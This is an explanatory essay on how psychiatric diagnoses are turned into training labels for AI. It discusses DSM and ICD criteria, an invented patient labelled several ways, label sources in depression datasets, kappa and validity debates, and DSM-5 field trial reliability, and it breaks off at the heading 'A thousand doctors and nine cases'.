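# What psychiatric AI is aligned to when its training labels are contested diagnoses

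## How does a psychiatric diagnosis become a training label?

Psychiatric AI is software that detects, diagnoses or rates mental disorders from data about people, such as recorded interviews, clinical notes, social media posts, brain scans and questionnaire answers. To build most such systems, developers collect data from many people, attach a label to each person ("major depressive disorder: yes"), and let a program adjust itself until it reproduces the labels. In oncology a label can rest on a biopsy, but depression has no single biological indicator, as Shani and Stade (2025) point out in *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, so its label has to come from somebody's judgement, usually guided by one of two manuals.

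### The manuals and their criteria

The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's (APA) handbook, gives criteria for each disorder but no guidance on treatment. The current edition, DSM-5-TR, is a text revision of the 2013 DSM-5. The World Health Organization's (WHO) International Classification of Diseases (ICD) covers all of medicine and supplies the codes in most health records. The APA calls the two "companion publications" in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and adds that "There are no DSM codes." An American clinician who diagnoses by DSM criteria bills under an ICD code.

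The latest revision, ICD-11, took effect in January 2022, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 132 countries are at various stages of adopting it. The United States still uses a version of ICD-10 for billing. Coded diagnoses are used for payment, planning and statistics, and WHO's page on the *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* now also mentions training AI systems.

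Major depression shows how a criteria list works. The DSM-5 names nine symptoms, which SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes* (2016), a comparison by the US agency for substance abuse and mental health, sets out in a table:

- depressed mood
- loss of interest or pleasure in almost all activities
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowing that others can see
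- fatigue
- a sense of worthlessness or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A person needs at least five of these symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. The symptoms must cause significant distress or get in the way of work, social life or other important activities. The diagnosis does not apply if a drug or a medical condition produces the symptoms, if a psychotic disorder explains them better, or if the person has ever had a manic or hypomanic episode.

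ICD-11 has nearly the same requirement, five symptoms from a list of ten, as the psychiatrist Mario Maj explains in *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*. Its wording is deliberately more flexible, to allow for cultural variation and clinical judgement, according to *Development and innovation in the ICD-11 chapter*. The DSM reads more like an algorithm, but the American Psychiatric Association warns in its *DSM-5-TR Update* (2022) against applying the criteria "in a rigid cookbook fashion". Someone still has to decide whether distress is significant, or whether tiredness comes from depression or a thyroid problem.

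The manuals also change, but the labels in existing datasets are not automatically updated. Several datasets still in circulation use diagnoses from the DSM-IV, published in 1994. In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association published a roadmap for the DSM that proposes a new structure and name, the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. There is also a separate, older dispute about whether the categories correspond to real conditions.

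### One patient, several labels

Nadia is an invented patient, a 46-year-old bookkeeper with type 2 diabetes. For six weeks she has taken no pleasure in her choir or her garden. She wakes at four, has little energy during the day, picks at her food and makes new mistakes at work. She would not call herself sad, and she blames the diabetes.

Suppose first that Nadia takes part in a research study. Shani and Stade describe the gold standard as a structured or semi-structured interview by a clinician, such as the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID). The interviewer works through the criteria, asking how often each symptom occurs and what it has stopped her from doing. Nadia has five symptoms. She has lost interest, sleeps badly, is exhausted, eats little and cannot concentrate. The interviewer must also decide whether diabetes accounts for the exhaustion. If it does, the count falls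 to four and her label is "no". This interviewer decides it does not, so her label is "yes".

Nadia's label would be different if it came from her health record. The only doctor she sees regularly works in a diabetes clinic, spends the appointment on her blood sugar and writes down "tired". The doctor enters no depression code, so a developer who builds a dataset from the codes will count her as healthy. *The validity of the patient health Questionnaire-9 to screen for depression* reports on SCID interviews with 323 patients with type 2 diabetes at clinics in Malawi. The interviews found major depression in 58 of them (18%), and the treating clinicians had diagnosed none of the 58. A model trained on those clinicians' diagnoses would have had no positive examples. If Nadia had gone to a family doctor instead, she might have received F32.9, the ICD-10 code for a single depressive episode,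 unspecified. Her label would then be "yes", but the code would not show which symptoms the doctor had counted.

Questionnaires are cheaper than either. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of the nine DSM symptoms has bothered them in the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total can reach 27. The PHQ-8 drops the question on suicidal thoughts and has a maximum of 24. On both, the usual threshold is 10 or more. Nadia gives herself 2 each for interest, sleep and energy, and 1 each for mood, appetite and concentration. Her total is 9, so her label is "no", though one more point on any question would make it "yes".

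DAIC-WOZ, a widely used collection of 189 interviews, takes its labels from a questionnaire, the PHQ-8. The interviewer was an animated character controlled by a hidden human operator. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) explains that participants filled in the PHQ-8 before the interview began. The label therefore comes from a participant's answers on a form rather than from the conversation that the model analyses. The threshold for depression also varies between papers. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) describes the depressed group as those scoring above 10, while other papers use 10 or more, so the label of a participant who scored exactly 10 depends on the paper.

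Moving a threshold further greatly changes the share of people labelled depressed. *Depression prevalence based on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* pooled studies of a questionnaire for new and expectant mothers. A cut-off of 9 classed 27.8% of the women as depressed, while a cut-off of 14 classed 9.0%, the same share as SCID interviews. That match held only on average. In individual studies, the figure from the cut-off of 14 differed from the interview figure by as much as 18 percentage points. Scales that clinicians fill in have the same problem. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) scored one set of consultations under three cut-offs on the Hamilton depression scale (8, 17 and 24) because there was no single obvious choice.

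Nadia might also label herself without knowing it. Years ago she wrote on Reddit, about a bad winter in her twenties, that her doctor had diagnosed her with depression. The RSDD dataset, which *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025) describes, consists of 9,921 users who made such a statement and 107,316 controls with similar activity on forums unrelated to mental health. Its compilers took each user's entire posting history, so they would label Nadia as depressed and include a decade of her posts about tomatoes. If she had never mentioned the diagnosis, she could have ended up among the controls. Shani and Stade note that people's reports of a past depression diagnosis agree only modestly with the results of diagnostic interviews.

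In the last route, a developer, or a language model working for the developer, writes a case from the manual and labels it with the diagnosis it was written to illustrate. The label is correct by construction because there is no real patient about whom it could be wrong. Nadia is also a case of this kind, though a less tidy one than a textbook vignette, which would have described her as sad.

Datasets often mix these routes. For *MF-GCN* (2025), a system that combines eye-tracking, faces and voices, psychiatrists examined the participants in person, but the final score came from the PHQ-9. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 text datasets, 33 on depression. Their labels came from DSM and ICD diagnoses, clinicians' scales, questionnaires, self-disclosure and, in one case, a keyword search, and most of the papers gave no reason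 for their choice. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) tests its methods on one dataset with PHQ-8 labels and another with clinicians' diagnoses, on the reasoning that a result that holds on both is less likely to be specific to one dataset.

### Training and scoring

The next step is supervised learning, which van Oosterzee (2024) describes in *AI and mental health*. Developers split the labelled data into a training set and a test set. They use the training cases and their labels to fit the program to patterns that separate "yes" from "no". They then give it the test cases without labels and count how often its answers match the labels they held back. Computer scientists call the labels "ground truth". Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) write in *Countering Privacy Nihilism* that developers have to "manufacture" ground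 truth when the data do not already contain it. Van Oosterzee calls the finished product an "expert mimicry" system, since the training rewards it for repeating what the labeller said.

A large language model may never train on these labels, because researchers can give it a transcript and ask for a rating. They still need a reference standard to compare the rating with, and that standard is very often the same label.

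The usual scores for a model are easiest to explain using a questionnaire. *The validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire for screening depression* compared the PHQ-9 with SCID interviews in 676 chronic-care patients in South Africa. The interviews found depression in 77 of them. At the usual cut-off of 10, the questionnaire identified 32 of the 77, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test finds, was 41.6%. Its specificity, the share of people without the disorder whom a test correctly clears, was 96.5%. Lowering the cut-off to 5 raised sensitivity to 80.5% and cut specificity to 71.8%. Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide, because the questionnaire classified 90.2% of patients correctly at the cut-off of 10, while labelling every patient as not depressed would have been correct for 88.6%.

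The AUC does not require choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the Malawi study, the PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.93 for major and minor depression together.

All these figures depend on the reference standard as much as on the test. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product*, a paper from sleep medicine, summarises a meta-analysis of the PHQ-9 in about 44,500 people. At a cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 0.88 against semi-structured interviews, in which a clinician can probe, and between 0.67 and 0.75 against fully structured ones, in which the questions are fixed. Some of that gap may come from differences between the people in the studies, but the questionnaire and its cut-off were the same throughout. Small test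 sets increase this dependence. In the July 2026 benchmark with two kinds of label, the final test on the PHQ-8 dataset used 23 held-out people, of whom six counted as depressed, so each of those six accounts for almost 17 percentage points of sensitivity.

### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability is how far repeated or independent assessments of the same person agree. Raw percentages flatter it, because two people who hand out diagnoses at random will sometimes coincide. Kappa corrects for this:

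kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30, but only 15 patients receive the diagnosis from both. Another 30 receive it from just one clinician and 55 from neither, so the clinicians agree on 70% of patients. By chance alone, they would both diagnose depression in 9% of patients (0.3 × 0.3) and both rule it out in 49% (0.7 × 0.7), for a total agreement of 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

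The same calculation can be used to compare two methods of labelling. *Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* applied both the PHQ-9, scored by a symptom-counting rule, and a fully structured interview to 4,483 German adults. The questionnaire classed 2.7% of them as depressed and the interview 3.9%, but only 1.5% were classed as depressed by both. The two methods agreed on about 96% of people because nearly everyone was healthy by either method, but kappa was only 0.43. Timing may explain part of the mismatch, because the researchers inferred current depression in the interview from when people had last had symptoms. Still, the questionnaire would have labelled fewer than four in ten of the interview's cases as depressed.

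Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Two interviewers who both attribute Nadia's exhaustion to diabetes agree perfectly, but both may be wrong. Shani and Stade observe that reliability sets the upper limit of validity, so a label that changes with the rater cannot be a very good measure of anything. But a reliable label can still be invalid. They warn that some depression questionnaires may consistently measure general distress or anxiety instead. Pooling several raters' judgements reduces the effect of their individual errors, but van Oosterzee argues that no amount of cleaning the labels will repair a category that was a poor measure to begin with.

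### What a model could be aligned to

In AI research, alignment is the fit between what a system does and what people want from it. A psychiatric model could be aligned to at least four things, which lead to the same answer in easy cases. Every labeller would label someone with severe, typical depression as depressed, and that person needs help by any standard. To find out which of the four a model follows, we have to look at patients like Nadia, for whom they lead to different answers.

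One possible target is Nadia's actual condition, whatever its name in the manuals. It could be depression, an effect of her diabetes, some of each, or a problem for which no current category is very useful. A second, narrower target is whether she meets the manual's criteria, which require five of the nine symptoms, impairment, and no exclusions.

A model can also learn the labeller's habits. A model trained on the diabetes clinic's records would do well on the clinic's test set by predicting "no" for Nadia, because doctors there do not look for depression. When the labels come from questionnaires, the patient is the labeller, and the model might learn Nadia's habit of playing down her symptoms on forms.

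Another consideration is the patient's benefit, meaning whether the model's answer leads to anything that makes her better off. This may not depend on whether she meets the diagnostic criteria. Shani and Stade point to evidence that depressive symptoms too mild for a DSM diagnosis are still associated with impairment, so Nadia might benefit from help when she has only four symptoms, or might not benefit even when she has five. None of her labels records whether anyone treated her or whether she recovered. A model trained on those labels can benefit her only to the extent that a diagnosis leads to useful care.

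## Why are the diagnostic categories contested?

Nadia's labels differed because the criteria for depression were applied to her differently by different people and on different forms. Psychiatrists also disagree about the criteria themselves. Two interviewers may both find five of the nine symptoms in a patient and still dispute whether everyone with five of the nine has the same illness. This is a dispute about validity, roughly whether a diagnosis picks out something real. *Psychiatry's New Validity Crisis* (Zautra, 2024) points out that the DSM's developers never adopted construct validity, the standard psychologists use for their tests. They instead judge diagnoses by a set of "validators" that dates back to 1970.

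### Validators

In the nineteenth century, doctors began to check their diagnoses against autopsy findings. Psychiatrists tried this too and mostly found nothing, as Ghaemi and Ruffalo recount in a Psychiatric Times essay, *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*. In *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (1970), Eli Robins and Samuel Guze instead proposed five kinds of evidence that could support a diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory studies, the exclusion of other disorders, follow-up of patients over time, and studies of their families. When they tried the method on schizophrenia, follow-up and family studies separated patients with a good prognosis from those with a poor one. They concluded that the good-prognosis group had a different illness rather than a mild form of the same one.

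The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler later extended the list and sorted it by time. The DSM-5-TR uses eleven validators in his three groups, which Zautra sets out:

- before the illness: whether it runs in families, social and cultural factors, environmental risks, earlier psychiatric history
- during it: cognitive and personality traits outside the criteria, biological markers, patterns of comorbidity, impairment
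- after it: whether the diagnosis stays the same, the course of the illness, the response to treatment

Six of these count as high priority: family patterns, biological markers, impairment and the three in the last group. In *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab objects that nobody has published a justification for that ranking. This matters because the validators do not all favour the same categories. The DSM-IV definition of schizophrenia, for example, predicts outcome well, largely because it requires the illness to have lasted some time already. A much broader definition, covering a whole "schizophrenia spectrum", is better at picking out a condition with high heritability. A committee that cares most about prognosis would therefore draw a narrower boundary than a geneticist would.

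### Gaps between disorders

Kendell and Jablensky (2003) give that example in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, where they also identify a deeper fault in the validators. Robins and Guze assumed that disorders were separate things and asked only which ones existed. For instance, they thought a raised rate of a disorder among patients' relatives was strong evidence of a "valid entity". But relatives would also have a raised rate if the disorder were the far end of a range that includes everyone.

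Kendell and Jablensky therefore proposed a stricter test. If depression and anxiety were separate conditions, a chart plotting every adult by their depressive and anxious symptoms would show two clouds of dots, with few dots between them and few between either cloud and the healthy. Kendell and Jablensky call such a sparse region a "zone of rarity". It can contain some cases. For example, some people have the extra chromosome of Down's syndrome in only some of their cells, but they are rare compared with those who have the full syndrome. A category can also pass the test if a more basic defining feature, such as a chromosome or a gene, clearly separates it from similar conditions, as happens with Down's syndrome and Huntington's disease.

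Most attempts to find such gaps around the common psychiatric syndromes had failed by 2003. But researchers had carried out few studies of the right kind, and some of those had found distinct clusters of patients with mania, depression and acute schizophrenia. Kendell and Jablensky therefore concluded that most diagnoses, including schizophrenia, had not been shown to be valid, but did not claim to have proved them invalid.

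A more recent study, *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria*, found that 58.7% of respondents with five or more clinical symptoms did not meet the criteria for any of ten DSM-5 disorders, though some of them might have fitted a disorder outside those ten. Respondents who met the criteria for at least one of the ten had 20 symptoms on average, far more than the three to six that each disorder requires.

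A diagnosis can fail Kendell and Jablensky's test of validity and still be worth making. They say it has utility if it gives non-trivial information about prognosis or likely treatment outcomes, or if it leads to testable claims about biological and social factors. In their view, validity is all or nothing and the same everywhere, while utility comes in degrees and depends on the setting. A diagnosis of bipolar disorder is very useful on an acute ward, where staff must decide whether a psychotic patient needs long-term medication. It is less useful in a rehabilitation programme where staff mainly want to know which residents take their medication. The distinction was new even for Kendell. As Zautra notes, Kendell had written a year earlier that statements about diagnostic validity were essentially statements about predictive power and practical utility.

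Ghaemi and Ruffalo think utility is a dangerous standard because, for much of the twentieth century, psychiatrists found it useful to regard homosexuality as a mental illness. This is a good argument against judging diagnoses by their convenience to the profession. It has less force against Kendell and Jablensky's definition of utility, under which a diagnosis must give a clinician information about prognosis, treatment or causes.

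Given this distinction, a model trained on diagnoses could produce useful output even if the category has no natural boundary. But the output would be useful only where the diagnosis itself is useful, so a good result on an acute ward would not show that the model is useful in rehabilitation.

### Labels that become things

The DSM-IV warned that its categories were not assumed to be discrete entities with absolute boundaries. In *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, Hyman (2010) argues that such warnings had little effect. Hyman, who directed the US National Institute of Mental Health from 1996 to 2001, describes the DSM as an "unintended epistemic prison". He calls the problem reification, which means treating a concept as though it were a thing. Most researchers knew that the categories were provisional, but grant reviewers and journal editors almost always required them to use DSM criteria.

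Cognitive problems in schizophrenia show how diagnostic criteria could affect which symptoms regulators accepted as targets for new drugs. Poor working memory and weak control of thought cause much of the disability that remains after antipsychotic drugs have reduced hallucinations and delusions, but the DSM-IV criteria did not mention them. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regarded the manual as the scientific consensus, held that it could not recognise these problems as a treatment target on its own. It changed its position only after a series of special meetings between government, universities and drug companies.

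Hyman was also baffled that many genetic studies had recorded only enough about their participants to assign a DSM diagnosis. The same practice limits anyone who wants to build a model on old research data, because if a study kept the diagnoses but not the symptoms behind them, nobody can later regroup its participants.

### 227 ways to be depressed

The criteria for depression allow so many combinations of symptoms that the label gives little information about which ones a person has. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine (126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1). Of these, 29 include neither low mood nor loss of interest (21 + 7 + 1), which leaves 227 combinations that qualify.

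Any two patients with the diagnosis must share at least one criterion, because each meets at least five of the nine, but they need not share more than one. Suppose that another invented patient, Daniel, has the four symptoms that the interviewer did not find in Nadia (low mood, agitation, a sense of worthlessness and thoughts of suicide) and sleeps eleven hours a night. The only criterion they share is disturbed sleep, but Nadia wakes at four and Daniel sleeps too much, so they have the same diagnosis with no symptom in common.

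Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, report that counting such opposites separately raises the number of possible symptom combinations from 227 to as many as 10,377. Another review, *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*, gives 16,400, because the number depends on how finely the criteria are divided. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues cite a study of 1,566 psychiatric outpatients in which 170 of the 227 combinations occurred. In another sample, which divided symptoms more finely, 3,703 outpatients had 1,030 different profiles, an average of fewer than four patients per profile.

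The DSM offers "specifiers" that should pick out more uniform groups, such as melancholic depression, in which pleasure disappears or good news no longer lifts the mood. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues tested this on data from STAR*D, a large American treatment trial. The 1,053 patients with melancholic depression had 646 different symptom profiles, and the specifiers made the groups no more uniform than chance would.

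Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) allows far more combinations, because its criteria list more symptoms in several clusters. *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* gives the DSM-5 count in its title, which is about eight times the DSM-IV count of 79,794.

These totals do not prove that the diagnoses are invalid. One disease can produce different symptoms in different people, and several diseases can produce the same ones. Many infections cause fever, headache and a rash, as Kendell and Jablensky observe, and doctors tell them apart by the organism responsible. Nobody has found a comparable cause by which to identify depression.

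### How the thresholds were set

Nadia's diagnosis depended on whether she had four symptoms or five. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, explained the choice of five by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Aftab, 2026) quotes this remark and gives a newer example. The people who wrote the criteria for prolonged grief reportedly required twelve months of symptoms, longer than the research supported, to avoid a public backlash.

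Time limits for other disorders are no better supported. DSM-III required six months of continuous illness for schizophrenia, and Hyman could find no empirical basis for that number. ICD-10 requires only one month of a cardinal symptom. The six-month rule made the diagnosis more consistent, though no more valid, and Hyman understands why the committee wanted a number, since clinicians would have interpreted a word like "chronic" in different ways.

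Many medical thresholds also divide a continuous range. Kendell and Jablensky give high blood pressure and diabetes as examples, so the same is true of Nadia's other diagnosis. But according to Aftab, doctors set the threshold for high blood pressure to manage the risk of heart disease, whereas the DSM's thresholds do not seem to optimise anything in particular. If that is right, a model that reproduces the five-symptom rule perfectly has learned a cutoff that a committee chose, and nobody has shown that people just above it need different care from people just below it.

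Kendell and Jablensky cite population surveys in which minor differences in the definition of major depression led to large differences in how common it appeared to be. They take this as further evidence that the diagnostic line does not fall in a natural gap.

### The case for keeping them

Jani Kajanoja and Jussi Valtonen have argued that psychiatric diagnoses merely repackage a patient's symptoms and cannot explain them. If "depression" means having five of nine listed symptoms, then telling Nadia that she is tired because she is depressed tells her nothing new. In *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, part of a 2024 exchange in *Psychiatric Times*, Ronald Pies and Mark Ruffalo reply that it does tell her something, because it attributes her tiredness to depression rather than, say, a virus.

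Pies and Ruffalo concede that clinicians often disagree about DSM diagnoses, that most of these diagnoses have no specific biological marker, and that none is a "natural kind" like gold, with an essence that exists whether or not anyone classifies it. They call the diagnoses "practical kinds" instead, psychologist Peter Zachar's term for patterns stable enough to be worth naming. They add that neurologists diagnose migraine from symptoms alone, and nobody accuses them of circular reasoning.

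Their best evidence is that some diagnoses predict outcomes. A diagnosis of schizophrenia, for example, is fairly stable and predicts how patients will be doing 13 years later. They also report from Pies's practice that many patients with bipolar disorder felt great relief at finally having an explanation for years of mood swings, and improved on lithium. This is a clinician's recollection rather than a study, but it describes a benefit that a list of symptoms might not have brought.

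The defence of the diagnostic categories is strongest for severe disorders. Pies and Ruffalo name bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder and anorexia as diagnoses with considerable validity. Ruffalo and Ghaemi's list of the few diagnoses that satisfy the classic validators is the same, except that it has borderline personality disorder instead of anorexia. Major depression is on neither list, yet most of the text datasets that Puspo and colleagues reviewed are about depression.

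Diagnoses also have practical uses that do not depend on their validity. Hyman notes that they affect insurance payments, disability decisions and help for children at school, and that without shared names clinicians could hardly compare patients or test treatments.

Aftab gives a different reason why loose categories do less damage than one might expect. *Making Sense of a World Where Most Psychiatric Diagnoses Are False* discusses a calculation by a pseudonymous colleague. Suppose 10% of the people a clinic assesses have a certain disorder, and the assessment is right about 85% of those who have it and 85% of those who do not. Out of 1,000 people, the clinic will correctly diagnose 85 and wrongly diagnose 135, so only 39% of its positive diagnoses will be correct. Aftab accepts the arithmetic but thinks clinics still function because most first treatments work across several diagnoses.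 If a doctor diagnosed depression in someone who strictly had generalised anxiety, the patient would probably get the same drug and much the same therapy.

In other cases the exact diagnosis matters. A doctor who mistakes bipolar disorder for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder may prescribe a stimulant and set off a manic episode. Two models with the same error rate could therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on which disorders they confuse.

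### The next DSM

In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association published a roadmap of five papers in which a committee on the manual's future and four of its subcommittees accept much of this criticism. According to Aftab, the committee agrees that DSM categories are not natural kinds, and one subcommittee says that only a minority of patients have the classic form of a single disorder. The committee would still keep categories, arguing that clinicians have to choose among a limited number of options and cannot wait for diagnostic tools until the true boundaries are known.

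A diagnosis would become one of four parts of an assessment. The other three would cover the patient's circumstances, including income, physical illness, functioning and quality of life; biological factors, which could include "candidate biomarkers" that research has yet to confirm; and transdiagnostic features such as anxiety. In one paper's example, a patient has prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. The record would list all three with their severity, along with a low income, the threat of losing a job, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, an overactive amygdala on a brain scan, and anxiety that occurs across the diagnoses. Clinicians who knew less about a patient could record only a broad category such as psychosis.

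The association also wants to replace the occasional printed edition with an online manual that it can update continually. According to radio station WBHM's report on the launch, *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*, the association had not set a strict timetable or settled on a name. Frequent updates would incorporate new evidence sooner, but they would also make labels from different years harder to compare, and a dataset would have to record which version of the criteria its labellers used.

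Aftab welcomes the plan but notes that it has no section for psychological factors such as personality or patterns of attachment, which clinicians use to choose and adapt a therapy. He also wants the manual to state how much evidence supports each diagnosis and threshold. It currently presents disinhibited social engagement disorder, a little-studied childhood condition, the same way as PTSD.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo are much harsher in *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (Psychiatric Times, May 2026). They say the plan adds biomarkers and social context to categories that nobody has shown to be real. By their count, the research criteria that preceded DSM-III covered 14 valid diagnoses and DSM-III listed 292, so 278 of them, or 95%, were invalid. The list did grow faster than the evidence, but a diagnosis that nobody has validated may still turn out to be valid, so the count doesn't establish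 that all 278 were invalid.

Ruffalo and Ghaemi offer three alternatives to the current DSM. Ruffalo would rank its diagnoses by the strength of their evidence, and Ghaemi would replace it with new research criteria based on symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers. They think the best option may be to abolish the DSM. Clinicians would then rely on textbooks and research, as other doctors do, and use ICD codes for billing.

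### No neutral test

All three proposals assume that psychiatrists could agree on what makes a diagnosis valid. Zautra doubts they could, because the DSM now has three rivals, each with its own standard of validity. HiTOP arranges symptoms into graded dimensions, RDoC starts from psychological and biological functions, and the network approach treats a disorder as a set of symptoms that cause one another, as when insomnia leads to fatigue and fatigue to low mood.

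Supporters of the four approaches would judge "major depression" by different tests. Defenders of the DSM would ask whether the diagnosis predicts the course of the illness and the response to treatment. HiTOP researchers would ask whether the nine symptoms rise and fall together in large samples. Network researchers would ask whether a theory of how the symptoms interact makes predictions that hold up when tested. RDoC researchers would mainly ask whether a biological mechanism underlies the symptoms. A category could do well on one of these tests and badly on the rest.

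Zautra illustrates the problem with a published dispute over HiTOP. HiTOP's critics argued that a good statistical fit does not make a classification valid and that HiTOP's approach cannot be falsified. Its supporters answered that fit to the data is itself a test. Neither side defined validity, and Zautra concludes that evidence alone could not settle the dispute.

Zautra recommends that the four camps keep their own standards of validity, criticise one another openly, and compare their systems by usefulness in the meantime. They have some common ground for this, because HiTOP and RDoC researchers began by rejecting the DSM's methods but have since returned to some of Robins and Guze's validators, including prognosis and response to treatment. The philosopher Miriam Solomon calls these validators "utilitators" because they can show that a diagnosis is useful whether or not it is valid. Zautra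 admits that the camps also disagree about usefulness, but he expects those disagreements to be easier to negotiate, because people can accept that a classification is useful to someone else without adopting it themselves.

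## How far do clinicians agree, and what limit does that put on a model's score?

A diagnosis is of little use under any standard of validity if it depends on who makes it. Suppose one psychiatrist diagnoses Nadia with depression on Monday, but another sees her on Thursday and does not. Her label then depends on which appointment the dataset records, and no model could work that out from her symptoms. Before publishing the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association ran a large study of how often clinicians disagree in this way.

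### The DSM-5 field trials

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) describes the design of the trials, which ran from December 2010 to October 2011 at eleven academic centres, seven for adults and four for children. The sites enrolled 2,246 patients, and more than 86% of them had two interviews with different clinicians, between four hours and two weeks apart. The organisers wanted a gap long enough to make the second diagnosis independent of the first, but short enough that few patients would recover or fall ill in between.

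The 279 clinicians did not know what anyone else had diagnosed. They had about as much training in the new criteria as any clinician could expect after publication, and interviewed patients in their usual way before filling in a computerised checklist of symptoms. The trials included patients with several disorders or an unclear clinical picture, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) report the results in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*. These are the kappas for six of the adult diagnoses:

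| Diagnosis | Kappa, all sites together | Kappa at each site |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.63, 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27, 0.73 |
| Borderline personality disorder | 0.54 | 0.34, 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39, 0.50 |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27, 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

In a clinic where 30% of patients receive a diagnosis of depression, a kappa of 0.28 means that a patient whom the first clinician diagnoses with depression has about a 50% chance of receiving the same diagnosis from the second, compared with 22% for a patient whom the first clinician does not diagnose.

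The DSM-5 left the DSM-IV criteria for major depression unchanged, so new wording cannot explain the low figure. For generalised anxiety, Regier and colleagues compared the old and proposed criteria and found similar kappas. They attributed the low agreement on both disorders to comorbidity and to the variety of patients who meet the criteria. At their Houston site, most patients with depression, PTSD, alcohol use disorder or generalised anxiety had more than one of the four. If one clinician records all four and another decides that PTSD accounts for everything, they agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. The Houston kappas of 0.69 for PTSD, 0.40 for alcohol use disorder and 0.25 for depression fit this account.

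*The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial in the American Journal of Psychiatry, adds that the depression criteria cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. It also notes that the clinicians had to make a diagnosis after a single interview, with little information from anyone else. A doctor who sees a patient for months might well be more consistent, but the trials did not examine that. Patients who rated their own depression twice were more consistent than the clinicians, with a coefficient above 0.6 on a scale similar to kappa's.

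The differences between sites matter almost as much as the averages. Agreement about bipolar I disorder was good at the Mayo Clinic (0.73) but poor in San Antonio (0.27), though clinicians at both sites used the same criteria. Regier and colleagues advise caution with the combined figures for this diagnosis and for borderline personality disorder, because the sites' confidence intervals do not overlap. The reliability of a DSM diagnosis depends on the clinic, its patients and the people who interview them, so a developer cannot look up a single figure and apply it to any dataset.

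### What counts as good

Regier and colleagues call a kappa of 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and one of 0.60 to 0.79 "very good". On that scale, agreement was at least good for 14 of the 23 adult and child diagnoses whose kappa could be estimated precisely enough, but "questionable" for major depression.

Psychiatrists were arguing about how to judge kappa values before the results were out. In January 2012 the statistician Helena Kraemer and other members of the DSM-5 team argued that a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (2012) reports her case that kappas for diagnoses in general medicine more often fall between 0.4 and 0.6 than above that range, and that studies that examine the same patient twice are rare and sometimes find lower kappas. Doctors who judged anaemia from the lining of the eyelid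 had kappas between 0.36 and 0.60, and kappas for pelvic examination findings ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. Kraemer also said that the methods of earlier DSM trials had "likely produced inflated results".

Robert Spitzer and colleagues replied that their own DSM-III trial had reached an overall kappa of 0.66 when two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, so ordinary clinicians could evidently do better than Kraemer expected. They added that one of the medical studies she cited, on skin infections in children, had described kappas of about 0.4 as poor. A response in Psychiatric Times said that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 would take psychiatry back more than 30 years, to DSM-II.

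Spitzer's comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the DSM-III trial measured agreement on broad groups such as "anxiety disorders", and it is easier to agree on a group than on a disorder within it. According to Regier and colleagues, the trial merged diagnoses into these groups because many had fewer than six patients. But Spitzer was right that weak agreement elsewhere in medicine does not make a diagnosis of depression any more dependable. Test labels with a kappa of 0.28 limit a model's score to the same degree whether that agreement is called acceptable or questionable.

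### A thousand doctors and nine cases

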